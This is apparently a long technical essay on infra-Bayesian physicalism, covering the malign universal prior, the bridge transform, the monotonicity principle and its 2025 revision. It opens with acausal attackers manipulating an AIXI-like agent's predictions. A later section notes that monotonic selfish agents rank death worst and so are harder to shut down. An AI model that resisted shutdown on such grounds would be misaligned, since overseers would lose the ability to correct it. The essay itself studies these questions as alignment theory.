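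The conclusion depends entirely on the four lengths in the formula, none of which is known. If the honest hypothesis is 100 bits shorter instead, the attackers' influence on the robot's beliefs is negligible. An honest hypothesis might also use the attackers' trick, by describing a simple universe whose inhabitants happen to enjoy making accurate predictions about ours. *Summary of the Acausal Attack Issue for AIXI* replies that it probably takes fewer bits to specify laws that eventually produce attackers than to specify an agent whose goal is to predict our universe accurately. That is plausible, since many different goals would give an agent a reason to attack, but it hasn't been calculated.

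One objection in the comments on the same essay is that there are "too many pigeons and not enough holes". There are only $2^{2900}$ strings of 2,900 bits, so they can describe at most one in $2^{100}$ of the worlds that need 3,000 bits. Attackers in simple universes can therefore target at most a tiny fraction of the complicated ones. The essay's answer is that attackers would not choose their targets at random, and a world where an AIXI-like agent is about to receive great power would be especially attractive. Another comment suggests that attackers could read the agent's actions and work out which world the actions come from. One program could then serve for many targets, although the attackers would still have to predict the first images before they had any actions to read.

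It is also unclear whether the attackers could know enough. Solomonoff induction is uncomputable, so nobody in a computable universe can run it to see exactly what it will predict. *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* discusses the sceptical objection that the attack requires a gap between the power needed to use the prior and the power needed to understand it well enough to control it. The reply there is that such gaps are common, because different algorithms for the same problem often differ greatly in efficiency. That helps explain the gap, but it doesn't show that attackers could exploit it as precisely as the argument requires.

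Another objection is that the probabilities are right but there is no attack. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* describes its author's earlier view that the universal prior simply reflects good reasoning, so if it gives a high probability to our being in a simulation, we should believe that too. The essay partly retracts this view. Kosoy's comparison of the robot with its engineers is a good reason to resist it, because the simulation's high probability comes from the length of one machine's bridge rule, which has no bearing on where the engineers live. A comment under the essay adds that no real robot could use Solomonoff induction, and that the argument may or may not apply to whatever approximation it used.

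Bridge rules may not be essential to Christiano's argument. *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case* argues that his argument depends little on Solomonoff induction and that a more general one can replace it. If so, an agent with a different prior might still have reason to think it was in a simulation. Removing the bridge rule would take away the attackers' extra advantage of hundreds of bits, but might leave part of their case intact.

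Kosoy also allows that some Cartesian agents might discover physicalism as one hypothesis among many, and then reason as physicalists. AIXI could not do this, because the hypothesis would have to include the agent's own source code, and AIXI is uncomputable, so its code would be infinitely long. An agent with access to a suitable computer might manage it, if the computer could run a short version of the agent's program. Kosoy thinks this would ease some of the problems, but that working out what such an agent had come to believe would still require a theory of physicalist reasoning.

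## Infra-Bayesian physicalism: hypotheses about physics and computation, 2021

In infra-Bayesian physicalism, Kosoy and Appel's theory, a hypothesis is about the state of the physical world and the outputs of programs. The agent knows its own source code and works out what a hypothesis predicts for it by finding the inputs on which that code runs. The theory therefore needs a definition of what it means for a physical world to run a program.

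### Programs and physical states

A computational universe assigns each program in a finite set an output from a fixed list of symbols, and Γ is the set of all computational universes. With three programs that each output 0 or 1, Γ has eight elements. Only one of them gives the correct output for all three, but an agent that hasn't run the programs doesn't know which.

*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* gives examples of what an element of Γ might specify, including the value of 7 × 9, whether 13,872,901,381 is prime, and the colour of one square in the Game of Life after a million steps. In one element of Γ, 7 × 9 is 63, and in another it is 42. Elements of Γ also assign outputs to programs that never finish, which isn't a problem because nothing in the physical world could contradict those outputs.

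Φ is the set of possible physical states, where a state is a complete history of the universe rather than a snapshot. For the toy world of a million cells, a state would list which cells are on at every step. Each hypothesis has its own Φ, so one hypothesis can describe particles and another quantum fields.

A physicalist hypothesis, Θ, is a joint belief about Γ and Φ. The belief has to be joint because physical events depend on the outputs of programs. Someone running a program on a laptop may not know what number it will output, but they know that the screen will show that number. Kosoy tells Filan that the theory would not work without such connections. The designers don't have to list which objects count as computers, because the prior covers many possible connections and the agent can learn which ones hold.

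Kosoy and Appel want a simplicity prior over these hypotheses but did not define one in 2021. Kosoy suggests adapting Solomonoff's prior by letting each program consult an oracle whose answers the agent knows nothing about.

### Beliefs without exact probabilities

Θ comes from infra-Bayesianism, a theory Kosoy and Appel had developed for agents whose hypotheses do not include the true environment. An agent smaller than its world is always in this position, as Soares's time-limited predictor was. Infra-Bayesianism represents what the agent doesn't know by a set of probability distributions, rather than a single one, and gives them no weights. This is known as Knightian uncertainty. The agent judges each option by its worst expected result across the distributions in the set.

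*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* illustrates the difference with a bet. A powerful predictor called Omega has two yes-or-no questions, each with an even chance of either answer, and asks one of them. A correct answer wins $1.10 and a wrong one loses $1. Bob, who uses a single distribution, assumes that his answers have no effect on the truth and expects to gain 5 cents per bet. But Omega can predict his answers. Both are right only a quarter of the time, and otherwise Omega asks a question that Bob will get wrong. Bob's average result is

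$$\tfrac14 \times 1.10 - \tfrac34 \times 1 = -0.475$$

dollars per bet. Ingrid's belief is a set that includes every way Omega might choose the question. Whatever answers she plans to give, some distribution in the set makes betting a loss on average, so she refuses and loses nothing. Her caution has a price, since she would also refuse if Omega chose at random.

A commenter under the same essay questions whether an agent needs to be able to simulate its world to learn about it. Suppose a learner must work out which of two functions it is dealing with. Given a network of points and lines, one function returns the size of the largest group of points that are all connected to one another, and the other returns the size of the largest group with no connections between them. Both are very hard to compute in general, but the learner can tell them apart by asking about a network of *n* points that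 are all connected, where the first function gives *n* and the second gives 1. The reply is that such cases are rare outside contrived examples, and that a list of hypotheses broad enough for the real world is unlikely to be both learnable and contain an exact description of that world. That seems right for an agent inside the universe, though it is a judgement about plausibility and not a theorem.

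These beliefs are built from contributions. A contribution is like a probability distribution over a finite set, except that its probabilities can sum to less than 1. The sum falls when the agent rules something out, because infra-Bayesianism deletes the probability of the excluded cases without scaling up the rest.

A belief is then a non-empty set of contributions. It must contain every mixture of its members and every limit of a sequence of them, and reducing any of the numbers in a member must give another member. Kosoy and Appel work with losses, which the agent tries to keep low, instead of rewards. If *L* is a loss that is never negative, its value under Θ is

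$$\Theta(L) = \max_{\theta \in \Theta} \sum_x \theta(x)\,L(x)$$

If rain brings a loss of 1, sunshine brings 0, and the chance of rain is between 0.3 and 0.6, the value is 0.6. Missing probability adds nothing to the sum, so it counts as a loss of 0.

### What it takes to run a program

Kosoy informally defines a universe as running a program if the universe would look different had the program's output been different. A calculator that displays the value of 7 × 9 meets this definition. According to *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, so does a collection of 63 objects in seven rows of nine. Running a program in this sense is much broader than executing it on a processor.

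Kosoy and Appel make this exact with a set α of the computational universes that the physical state leaves open. A fact is manifest if it holds in every universe in α. If 7 × 9 is 63 in all of them, the physical world fixes that output, so it runs the program. If the answer is 63 in one universe in α and 42 in another, nothing in the physical world depends on which is right. In an intermediate case, two programs each output 0 or 1, and α contains universes where both output 0 and universes where both output 1, but no others. The physical state then fixes that the outputs match, but neither output on its own.

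The bridge transform turns a hypothesis Θ about pairs (*y*, *x*) into a belief Br(Θ) about triples (*y*, α, *x*), where *y* is a computational universe, *x* is a physical state and α is the set of computational universes that *x* does not rule out. A contribution over triples belongs to Br(Θ) if it meets two conditions.

The membership test is that every triple with positive weight has *y* in α. Otherwise the physical state would rule out the actual outputs.

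The switching test must hold for every function *s* from Γ to Γ. For each *s*, we replace *y* with *s(y)* in every triple, delete any triple where *s(y)* is not in α, and drop α from the rest. The resulting weights on the pairs (*s(y)*, *x*) must form a contribution in Θ. So if α leaves an output open, the hypothesis must allow that output together with the same physical state.

Suppose the only program outputs 0 or 1, and the physical state copies that output. Θ then allows only the pairs (0, 0) and (1, 1), with complete uncertainty between them. The triple (0, {0,1}, 0) treats the program as not run, while (0, {0}, 0) treats it as run. Both pass the membership test, because 0 is in both sets. There are four ways to change the output.

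| Change to the output | From (0, {0,1}, 0) | From (0, {0}, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Keep it | (0, 0), allowed | (0, 0), allowed |
| Swap 0 and 1 | (1, 0), excluded | deleted |
| Make it 0 | (0, 0), allowed | (0, 0), allowed |
| Make it 1 | (1, 0), excluded | deleted |

The triple (0, {0,1}, 0) fails because switching the output to 1 gives a pair in which the state no longer copies the output. The triple (0, {0}, 0) passes because deleting it leaves a contribution with no weight, which every belief contains. By the same reasoning, (1, {1}, 1) passes and (1, {0,1}, 1) fails. The bridge transform therefore treats the program as run in every case.

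Suppose the physical state is 0 whatever the program outputs. Θ allows (0, 0) and (1, 0), so (0, {0,1}, 0) passes, which means the program may not be running. But (0, {0}, 0) also passes, so it may be running. The transform can establish that a program runs but never that it doesn't, which leads to a restriction on the agent's losses called the monotonicity principle.

### Detail and mixtures

Kosoy and Appel say that most of the case for the definition comes from its mathematical properties, and that they did not start from the intuitive reading of the two tests. The proofs in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, an appendix to the theory, establish several of these properties. Dropping α from Br(Θ) gives back the original hypothesis, so the transform leaves beliefs about physics and program outputs unchanged. A more detailed description of the physical world can add manifest facts but cannot remove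 any. In Garrabrant's framework, by contrast, recording the temperature of the prime-testing AI took away one of its observations.

Kosoy and Appel apply the bridge transform to each hypothesis separately and average the results afterwards, because averaging first can lose the information that a program is running. Suppose one hypothesis is that the state copies the program's output, and another is that the state is the opposite of the output. The program runs under both. But averaging the two with equal weight gives a belief in which the state is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the output, so under that belief the program might not be running. Transforming each hypothesis separately would be necessary anyway, because different hypotheses can have different sets of physical states.

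These properties make the definition well behaved, but they don't show that it is the only reasonable one. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* proposes future work to find a set of properties that only one transform could satisfy.

### A program that only shifts the odds

In many cases the output of a program affects the physical world without determining it. Suppose a lamp is on with probability 0.8 and off with probability 0.2 if a program outputs 0. If the program outputs 1, the probabilities are 0.3 and 0.7. The total variation distance between the two distributions is half the sum of the differences:

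$$\tfrac12\bigl(|0.8-0.3| + |0.2-0.7|\bigr) = 0.5$$

The same lamp could work by a fair coin toss. On heads, the program has no effect, and the lamp comes on with probability 0.6. On tails, the lamp is on if the program outputs 0 and off if it outputs 1. The lamp is therefore on with probability ½ × 0.6 + ½ × 1 = 0.8 when the output is 0, and with probability ½ × 0.6 = 0.3 when the output is 1.

The bridge transform gives a matching result. When the output is 0, one contribution that passes both tests has these weights:

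| Triple | Weight |
|---|---|
| (0, {0,1}, on) | 0.3 |
| (0, {0,1}, off) | 0.2 |
| (0, {0}, on) | 0.5 |

Switching the output to 1 deletes the last row and leaves weights of 0.3 for "on" and 0.2 for "off". When the output is 1, the hypothesis allows up to 0.3 for "on" and 0.7 for "off", so the contribution passes.

No contribution can give more weight to the triples that treat the program as not run. If such triples with the lamp on had a weight above 0.3, changing every output to 1 would break the limit for "on". If such triples with the lamp off had a weight above 0.2, changing every output to 0 would break the limit for "off". The upper probability that the program is not run is therefore 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5, or 1 minus the total variation distance. The lower probability is 0, because the program might always be running. *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* proves this formula for any program with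 two outputs and any finite set of physical states.

### Why a single distribution is not enough

The bridge transform gives poor results if Θ is an ordinary probability distribution. Suppose the agent assigns probability ½ to each of a program's two outputs and thinks the physical state is the same either way. Nothing in the world depends on the program's output, so it should be possible that the program isn't running.

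Let *m* be the total weight of the triples where α is {0,1}, and let *a* and *b* be the weights of the triples where α is {0} and {1}. Changing every output to 0 leaves a weight of *m* + *a* on output 0, and changing every output to 1 leaves *m* + *b* on output 1. Neither can exceed ½, so

$$(m+a) + (m+b) \le 1, \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad m+a+b \le 1-m$$

If no probability is missing, the left-hand side of the second inequality is 1 and *m* must be 0. The program then counts as running, although nothing depends on it. If the agent is certain of the output, *m* must be 0 even when some probability is missing. For example, an agent that is sure that 2 + 2 is 4 will find that every universe it considers computes 2 + 2.

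With Knightian uncertainty, Θ contains one distribution that is certain of 0 and another that is certain of 1. Switching the output turns each distribution into the other, so a contribution can put all its weight on {0,1} and pass. An agent can meaningfully ask whether the world runs a program only if the agent has Knightian uncertainty about the program's output. Manifest facts therefore depend on the hypothesis as well as on the physical world, so it is unclear how objective they are.

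### Finding the agent in the world

The agent's program, *G*, takes a history *h* of actions and observations and outputs the next action. A program can obtain its own source code by a standard technique called quining, so the agent can reason about which inputs a hypothetical world gives to *G*.

In Kosoy's example, an agent is about to enter a room and will then lift one of its hands. To find out whether a hypothesis predicts a red room, the agent compares what happens if *G* outputs "left" after the input "red room" with what happens if it outputs "right". If the physical world differs between the two cases, something in that world runs *G* on that input, so the hypothesis predicts that the agent will see a red room. This calculation replaces the bridge rule. The robot's hypothesis about particles does not have to specify which particles make up its camera, because the robot can look for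 the events that depend on its own program.

A hypothesis may also predict that the agent sees both a red room and a green one. The world then runs *G* on both inputs, so there are in a sense two copies of the agent. But the number of copies with the same input makes no difference, unlike in UDASSA, where a second copy of an experience doubles its measure. Kosoy argues that this number isn't well defined. Two servers running the same AI in different rooms look like two copies, and they might still count as two if they stood side by side. It is much less clear whether one machine that computes every byte twice to guard against errors counts as two.

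The agent chooses a complete policy in advance, with an action for every history, and does not update its beliefs when it sees a red room. A hypothesis where *G* never runs on a red room gives the same loss whatever the policy prescribes for red rooms, so it has no effect on what the agent chooses to do in them. If the two cosmologies have equal prior weight and the robot's actions matter equally wherever it exists, the cosmology in which someone usually builds the robot therefore has nine million times as much influence on its policy as the one in which someone almost never does. A hypothesis in which *G* runs on every possible input also usually has little influence, because everything happens whichever policy the agent chooses.

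*Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* applies the same method to a toy model of an agent with a memory tape in a quantum environment. The agent has complete Knightian uncertainty about its own policy, and the bridge transform determines which copies of it exist, each with different observations on its tape. When Kosoy spoke to Filan in 2022, she believed this approach would reproduce the normal predictions of quantum mechanics but had written out the details only for some simple cases.

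### Comparing policies

To evaluate a policy π, the agent keeps only the contributions that are consistent with following π and finds the worst expected loss among them. For this to work, the agent also needs Knightian uncertainty about its own choice. Suppose an agent uses a single distribution that assigns probability 0.9 to lifting its left hand, for a loss of 0.5, and 0.1 to lifting its right, for a loss of 0.8. Keeping only the case that matches each action gives 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 for the left hand and 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 for the right. The worse action looks better only because the agent considers it unlikely. If the belief instead contains a full distribution for each action, the agent gets the correct losses, 0.5 and 0.8.

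Emmy is certain that she won't take the $10 bill, so deleting cases would give taking it a loss of 0, however bad taking it might be. Kosoy and Appel's agent avoids both this problem and Emmy's division by zero because it never forms a definite prediction of its own policy.

Choosing *G*'s output on a given input changes what happens wherever *G* runs on that input. In the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy, the choice determines both players' moves, so the agent cooperates.

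The simplest version of this rule would require *G* to follow π on every possible history, including those that give the robot false memories. For example, someone might run the robot's program on a history in which it saw a red room, lifted its left hand and then heard a bell, although nothing ever ran the program on the red room alone. If the robot had to choose its actions for such cases too, it could not treat its memories as evidence about the world, and so it could not learn.

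Kosoy and Appel therefore require *G* to follow π only on histories that the agent has actually reached. The world must have run *G* at every earlier stage of the history, and each remembered action must be the one that *G* outputs at that stage, so if the history includes the action *a* after an earlier history *g*, then *G(g)* must equal *a* in every element of α. The agent can also run other programs on a computer, and the history must not include a wrong result from that computer. Gaps in time don't matter. A robot that is switched off for a week has a continuous history if its next observation follows the last one in its memory.

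The loss of a policy is then

$$L_{\text{pol}}(\pi) = \max_{\theta \in B_\pi} \sum_{(y,\alpha)} \theta(y,\alpha)\,L(y,\alpha)$$

To form the set $B_\pi$, the agent applies the bridge transform to every hypothesis, drops the physical states, and averages the results using the prior. It then keeps the contributions that give weight only to pairs (*y*, α) in which *G* follows π on the histories it has actually reached. The best policy has the lowest $L_{\text{pol}}$.

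In 2021, Kosoy and Appel called this treatment of histories tentative because they had only one result to support it, a proof that the set of allowed pairs doesn't depend on what π prescribes for histories that π itself would never produce. They had no theorem about learning, but Kosoy expected that if an experiment that did the agent little harm revealed which universe it was in, the agent would do about as well as if it had known from the start. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) still describes the lack of a learning theory as the biggest gap in the framework.

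Kosoy and Appel also define a score for an agent's source code. If *p* is the probability that a policy drawn at random from some baseline does at least as well as the agent's policy, the score is $-\log p$. With logarithms to base 2, an agent scores 10 if only one random policy in 1,024 does at least as well. No agent can have an infinite score, and the score isn't defined for uncomputable agents, so AIXI has no obvious counterpart in the theory.

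### Losses that depend on computations

The loss *L(y, α)* depends on the outputs of programs and on which of them are manifest, but not on the physical state. One reason is that each hypothesis has its own set of physical states, Φ. A designer who wants paperclips can't write a single loss function on physical states that works for hypotheses about particles, quantum fields and unknown kinds of matter.

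The designer could add a translation from each Φ into a fixed vocabulary that includes paperclips, but this translation would be a new bridge rule. Once a hypothesis contained the translation, an exception such as "if all the paperclips are red, the fine-structure constant doubles" would take few extra bits, just like the exception for a black camera image. An acausal attacker could also exploit the translation by arranging its own world so that paperclips could be identified there with a very short rule.

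Instead, the designer chooses a theory of physics in which paperclips can be defined, and the loss depends on whether the world runs a simulation of that theory with paperclips in it. Kosoy and Appel work this out for an agent that tries to maximize the number of gliders (small patterns that move across the grid) in the Game of Life. The relevant programs calculate the later states of cells from earlier ones. A stretch of the game's history counts as real if the manifest facts include the results of all these calculations, back to the first step.

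They suggested the same approach for Soares's example of diamonds. The designers then don't have to find carbon atoms inside the agent's model of physics, but the agent has to learn how real diamonds relate to the outputs of the programs that define them. Kosoy and Appel also did not know how to handle a defining theory that involved chance.

Under this approach, the agent must treat a simulation of something as being as good as the thing itself, which Kosoy accepts. Filan asks about a quantum universe that simulates a classical one, and a classical universe that simulates a quantum one. The agent can't prefer either if both run the same programs. Someone who wants real diamonds rather than a detailed simulation of them cannot express that preference in this theory.

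A selfish agent cares only about its own experiences, so the relevant program is *G*. An ordinary loss function assigns a number to each complete life, or "destiny", which is a full sequence of actions and observations up to a fixed final step. To get the corresponding physicalist loss, each history that the agent has really experienced is assigned the highest loss of any destiny that could follow it, and the physicalist loss is the lowest of these values. If the world runs *G* through one complete life and on nothing else, the physicalist loss equals the ordinary loss of that life.

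### Recovering the Cartesian model

If a fixed boundary between agent and environment exists, the physicalist theory should agree with the ordinary one, and Kosoy and Appel proved that it does under certain assumptions. In this case, the only programs are *G* applied to each possible history, so an element of Γ is a complete policy. A physical state is a destiny. The Cartesian environment *W* assigns each policy a set of distributions over destinies. The physicalist hypothesis combines *W* with complete Knightian uncertainty about the policy.

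Suppose the robot sees a red or a green room, each with probability ½, and then lifts its left or right hand. It has four possible policies, because it can lift either hand in either room. If it sees red and lifts its left hand, the destiny is consistent with the two policies that prescribe "left" for red, and these make up α. They agree about the red room and disagree about the green one, so the world runs *G* on red and need not run it on green. In this setting, the manifest facts are just the actions that the agent takes in the situations it meets.

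Let the losses be as follows.

| | Left hand | Right hand |
|---|---|---|
| Red room | 0 | 1 |
| Green room | 1 | 0.5 |

The policy "left for red, right for green" has an ordinary expected loss of ½ × 0 + ½ × 0.5 = 0.25. The physicalist calculation also gives 0.25. It puts half the weight on a pair where the robot has experienced "red, left", with a loss of 0, and half on a pair where it has experienced "green, right", with a loss of 0.5. Other elements of Γ can't increase the result, because the agent deletes any case where *G* departs from the policy in a room the robot has actually seen.

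Kosoy (2021), in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, the second appendix of proofs, shows that the two losses are equal for every policy and every such *W*:

$$\bigl(\text{Br}(\Theta_W) \cap \top_{C^\pi}\bigr)(L_{\text{phys}}) = W(\pi; L)$$

On the left, $\Theta_W$ is the hypothesis built from *W*, and the intersection with $\top_{C^\pi}$ keeps only the cases consistent with π. $L_{\text{phys}}$ is the physicalist version of the selfish loss *L*. The right-hand side is the worst expected loss of π under *W*.

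The theorem assumes that the set of possible lives is finite and that the agent is selfish. It also assumes that *W* is causal, meaning that what happens to the agent can depend on its past actions but not on what it would have done in situations that never arise. Finally, if the agent uses its computer to run its own program, the results must match its policy. Together, the last two assumptions imply that the computer can simulate the agent only on histories it has already lived through.

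The two losses can differ if the environment contains a predictor. Suppose the robot always sees a green room, but a predictor also runs its program on a red room, and the result leaves a trace in the world. With the policy "left for red, right for green", the ordinary loss is 0.5, because the robot sees green and lifts its right hand. The physicalist loss is the lowest loss among the program's experiences. It is 0 here, because the program also experienced seeing red and lifting its left hand. Kosoy and Appel regard this as an artifact that a different loss function should avoid, at least for agents that aren't selfish.

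They also proved a version for an agent whose computer can run programs other than its own. The bridge transform may then leave open whether the world runs those other programs, but this doesn't affect a selfish agent's loss. The proof assumes that the other programs' outputs don't depend on the agent's policy. An agent that runs simulations of itself breaks this assumption, and according to the theory it should expect to experience those simulations.

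## The requirement that more computation is never worse, 2021 to 2025

Kosoy and Appel's theory puts an awkward limit on what an agent can want. The bridge transform can show that the physical world runs a program but never that it doesn't, so an agent that plans for the worst case must assume that any computation it dislikes may already be happening, no matter what the agent does. Kosoy and Appel therefore adopted the monotonicity principle, which requires that an agent's loss never rise when more facts about computations become manifest.

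### Why the transform never rules a program out

In the transform's triples (*y*, α, *x*), a smaller α means that the physical state *x* fixes more facts about outputs. If a triple passes both of the transform's tests, it still passes them after we replace α with a smaller set that contains *y*. It passes the membership test because *y* is in the set, and it passes the switching test because a smaller set can cause more deletions but can't produce any new pairs.

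We can keep shrinking the set until it contains only *y*. The physical state then fixes the output of every program, so every program runs. Every hypothesis therefore allows that the world runs every program.

Kosoy and Appel accepted this because a description of the world may leave out small features, and those features may depend on programs that don't affect anything in the description. For example, a hypothesis about the furniture in a room can't rule out that a chip in the wall is testing numbers for primality. If the transform ruled out programs from a coarse description, a more detailed description could contradict that result.

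The trouble comes from combining this with worst-case planning. With the lamp whose odds of coming on depend on a program's output, the upper probability that the program is not run was 0.5. An agent that wants the program to run, with a loss of 1 if it doesn't and 0 if it does, therefore has a worst expected loss of 0.5. With a lamp that copied the output, its worst expected loss would be 0, so it has a reason to prefer that lamp. An agent that wants the program not to run has a worst expected loss of 1 with either lamp or with none, so its preference can't affect anything it does.

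The same happens with any loss function *L* that sometimes rises as more facts become manifest. Kosoy and Appel prove that its worst expected value always equals that of

$$L^{\max}(y,\alpha) = \max_{y \in \alpha' \subseteq \alpha} L(y,\alpha')$$

which is the highest loss that could result if the world ran at least as much as α indicates. $L^{\max}$ obeys the monotonicity principle even when *L* does not, and the agent behaves as if $L^{\max}$ had been its loss function from the start.

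### The red room and the green room

Kosoy explains the principle with a selfish agent that cares about only two experiences, being in a red room and being in a green room. It has no memory and never goes from one room to the other. The world can run the agent's program on "red", on "green", on both or on neither. If we ignore facts that link the two, such as the agent acting the same way in both rooms, the principle requires

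$$L_{\text{neither}} \ge L_{\text{red}}, \quad L_{\text{neither}} \ge L_{\text{green}}, \quad L_{\text{red}} \ge L_{\text{both}}, \quad L_{\text{green}} \ge L_{\text{both}}$$

Seeing neither room must be the worst case, and seeing both must be the best. The agent can still prefer green to red because the principle doesn't compare those two.

Now suppose a designer wants an agent that would rather not exist than see only the red room.

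| | Neither | Red only | Green only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended loss | 5 | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Loss the agent acts on | 10 | 10 | 6 | 6 |

With $L^{\max}$, in the second row, the agent no longer prefers non-existence to the red room. It also has no reason to keep a copy of itself out of the red room if another copy is in the green one.

### Death and extra copies

For a selfish agent, death means that the world stops running its program, so death must be the worst outcome. Kosoy and Appel point out that this makes such an agent harder to shut down. Extra copies of the program can never make the outcome worse for the agent. In Kosoy and Appel's version of a selfish loss, the agent's loss is the lowest loss among its copies. If two copies have losses of 0.9 and 0.2, the agent's loss is 0.2, and adding a third copy with a loss of 1 doesn't change it.

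Kosoy notes that a sum over programs would also satisfy the principle, and chose the minimum because it seemed less extreme. But every term in such a sum would have to reduce the loss or leave it unchanged, so even a miserable life could not increase the loss.

Unselfish agents face the same restriction on a larger scale. For them, the worst outcome is the destruction of everything that matters to them, and creating another world, causally unconnected to ours, can never make things worse. Most people can imagine a world so full of suffering that it would be better if it did not exist, but a monotonic agent cannot share that judgement.

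Kosoy and Appel thought that if an AI learned a person's loss function and acted on the monotonic version, the result would probably be close to what the person wanted. The AI might choose wrongly between the destruction of everything and an even worse future, but it would face only those options if something had already gone terribly wrong. It might also create several disconnected worlds, some of them bad, though it would usually have no incentive to.

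They added that this needed more careful analysis. The first case does seem more serious than they suggest, because it can arise from ordinary risks. Suppose one plan has a 1% chance of leading to a future worse than extinction, while another has a 1.1% chance of leading to extinction, and both otherwise turn out equally well. Many people would choose the second plan, but a monotonic agent would choose the first.

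### The four responses of 2021

Kosoy and Appel did not know what to make of the principle, and offered four responses, roughly in order of plausibility. The first was that perfect physicalists must obey it, but humans are not perfect physicalists. Our ancestors' environment didn't require them to be, and people took many centuries to stop treating human minds as metaphysically special. Explaining human preferences might then require a theory of Cartesian agents in a physicalist universe, perhaps with an extra part to predict which of several copies "I" will experience being. That part would resemble Hutter's program for locating the observer, so this response would bring back some of the privilege to explain human preferences.

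Alternatively, something might be wrong with the mathematics. Kosoy and Appel mentioned a simple repair, keeping only the parts of the transform in which the world runs as little as possible. They expected this to make the agent worse at learning, because a more precise hypothesis would no longer always lead to more precise conclusions about what runs.

Their third suggestion was that an agent can never be sure what death is like. It has never died before, so a reasonable prior gives some probability to outcomes that only look like death. An agent that prefers death to torture might then have a prior that favours afterlives. This explanation could reproduce the person's choices, but it gets their reasons wrong. It implausibly implies that evidence against an afterlife should make someone in agony more anxious to stay alive.

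The last option was to accept the principle and all its odd consequences. About a year later, Kosoy called the apparent conflict with human preferences the strongest objection to the theory. Every solution she knew of still required "biting a strange philosophical bullet", but the theory remained her best guess about naturalised induction.

### A transform that can rule programs out

In April 2025, Ogren returned to the easy repair in *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, and credited Kosoy with all the mathematics. The essay calls the 2021 version the liberal bridge transform and replaces it with a conservative one, which allows the conclusion that a program is not running.

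The new definition depends on the information order, which ranks contributions by how much they leave open. One contribution is below another if we can match all its weight to weight that the other puts on triples with the same *y* and *x* and the same or a larger α. A contribution is maximal if no other contribution in the transform is above it. In a maximal contribution, the physical world gives as little information about computations as the hypothesis allows.

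We construct the conservative transform by keeping only the maximal contributions of the liberal one. We then apply every possible switch of outputs to them and delete any triple whose new *y* falls outside α. This ensures that if the physical world leaves several outputs open, the belief allows for all of them. Finally, we add the mixtures, limits and reduced versions needed to make the result a belief.

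Suppose the physical state is 0 whatever a program outputs. The liberal transform allows both (0, {0,1}, 0), where the program is not run, and (0, {0}, 0), where it is. The conservative transform keeps only the first, which is above the second, along with the matching triple for output 1, so under it the program is not running. If the state copies the output instead, the liberal transform allows only (0, {0}, 0) and (1, {1}, 1). The conservative transform keeps both, so the program is running. An agent that wants the program not to run has a loss of 0 when the state is always 0 and a loss of 1 when the state copies the output, so it can act on its preference.

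Agents that already obeyed the monotonicity principle are unaffected as long as their hypotheses stay the same. For a monotonic loss, some maximal contribution always gives the worst case, so both transforms produce the same value.

Other agents gain a good deal from dropping the monotonicity principle. A selfish agent with several copies no longer has to judge its situation by the best-off copy alone. The essay also says that physicalist agents can avoid "mindcrime", harming a simulated person by simulating them in detail. An agent that wants to know how someone would react to bad news could narrow down the answer with rough reasoning instead of running the full simulation. But it has a reason to avoid the simulation only if running it can raise the agent's loss, which the monotonicity principle forbids. The essay warns that a fear of mindcrime may interfere with learning.

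### What the new transform proves and loses

*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* defines a computationalist hypothesis as a belief about pairs (*y*, α) that satisfies two conditions. Every *y* with positive weight must be in its α, and switching outputs and deleting the impossible cases must always give another member of the belief. If such a hypothesis allows universe 1 with the set {1, 2, 3}, it must also allow universes 2 and 3 with that set. An agent with such a hypothesis therefore can't be confident of a program's output unless the world runs the program.

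The essay proves that the conservative transform always produces a computationalist hypothesis, once we drop the physical states. It also proves that applying the transform to a computationalist hypothesis, with α as the physical state, gives back the same hypothesis. The conservative transform can therefore produce every computationalist hypothesis, including those in which a given program is not running. The liberal transform cannot produce those, because its results always allow for a world that runs everything.

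If a computer runs program A exactly when program B outputs 0, then whether A runs reveals something about B's output. The essay proves that B must then be running too, at least in part, and in full if B has only two possible outputs. The essay also shows that mixtures and intersections of computationalist hypotheses are themselves computationalist hypotheses, and describes this as weak evidence that the concept is natural.

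As Kosoy and Appel had predicted, removing possibilities from a hypothesis can add possibilities to the result under the conservative transform. This never happens under the liberal transform. A footnote to the essay gives an example with two computational universes, 1 and 2, and a single physical state. An agent that knows nothing about which universe is correct gets only (1, {1,2}) and (2, {1,2}), so it is sure that the physical state has no connection to the computation. An agent that knows universe 1 is correct gets (1, {1}), so it is sure that the computation runs. The second hypothesis is strictly more precise than the first, yet it leads to a possibility that the first had excluded.

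If the agent has a loss of 1 when the computation runs, its worst expected loss rises from 0 to 1 once it learns the answer. This is strange, because ruling out possibilities should never make the worst case worse. The liberal transform avoids the jump, but only by giving a loss of 1 from the beginning.

Adding physical detail can have a similar effect. Under the conservative transform, a description of a room that omits a lamp may imply that a program isn't running. If a fuller description includes the lamp, which copies the program's output, then the program was running all along. The transform treats a connection missing from the description as missing from the world, which is reasonable for a complete physical theory but risky for a rough one. Nobody has shown how much this harms learning in practice, since neither version of the theory has guarantees about learning.

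### Quantum measurement with many copies

The largest application of the theory so far uses the liberal transform. In the Copenhagen interpretation of quantum mechanics, a system's state collapses when someone observes it, and the Born rule gives the probability of each result. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* keeps the Born rule but drops the collapse. In its toy universe, the physical state lists a result for every measurement that anyone could make on the agent and its environment together. Each result has its Born-rule probability, with Knightian uncertainty about how the results of different measurements are correlated.

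The bridge transform then gives probabilities for the agent's observations that differ from the Copenhagen ones. Suppose the agent reads a quantum bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and then presses a left or right button. Its policy is to press left whatever it reads. Under two alternative policies, it would press right after reading 0. The essay describes a measurement on the whole system with one result whose probability is 2/3 under the actual policy and 0 under both alternatives. Whenever that result occurs, the physical state fixes what the agent does after reading 0, so the agent's program runs on that reading.

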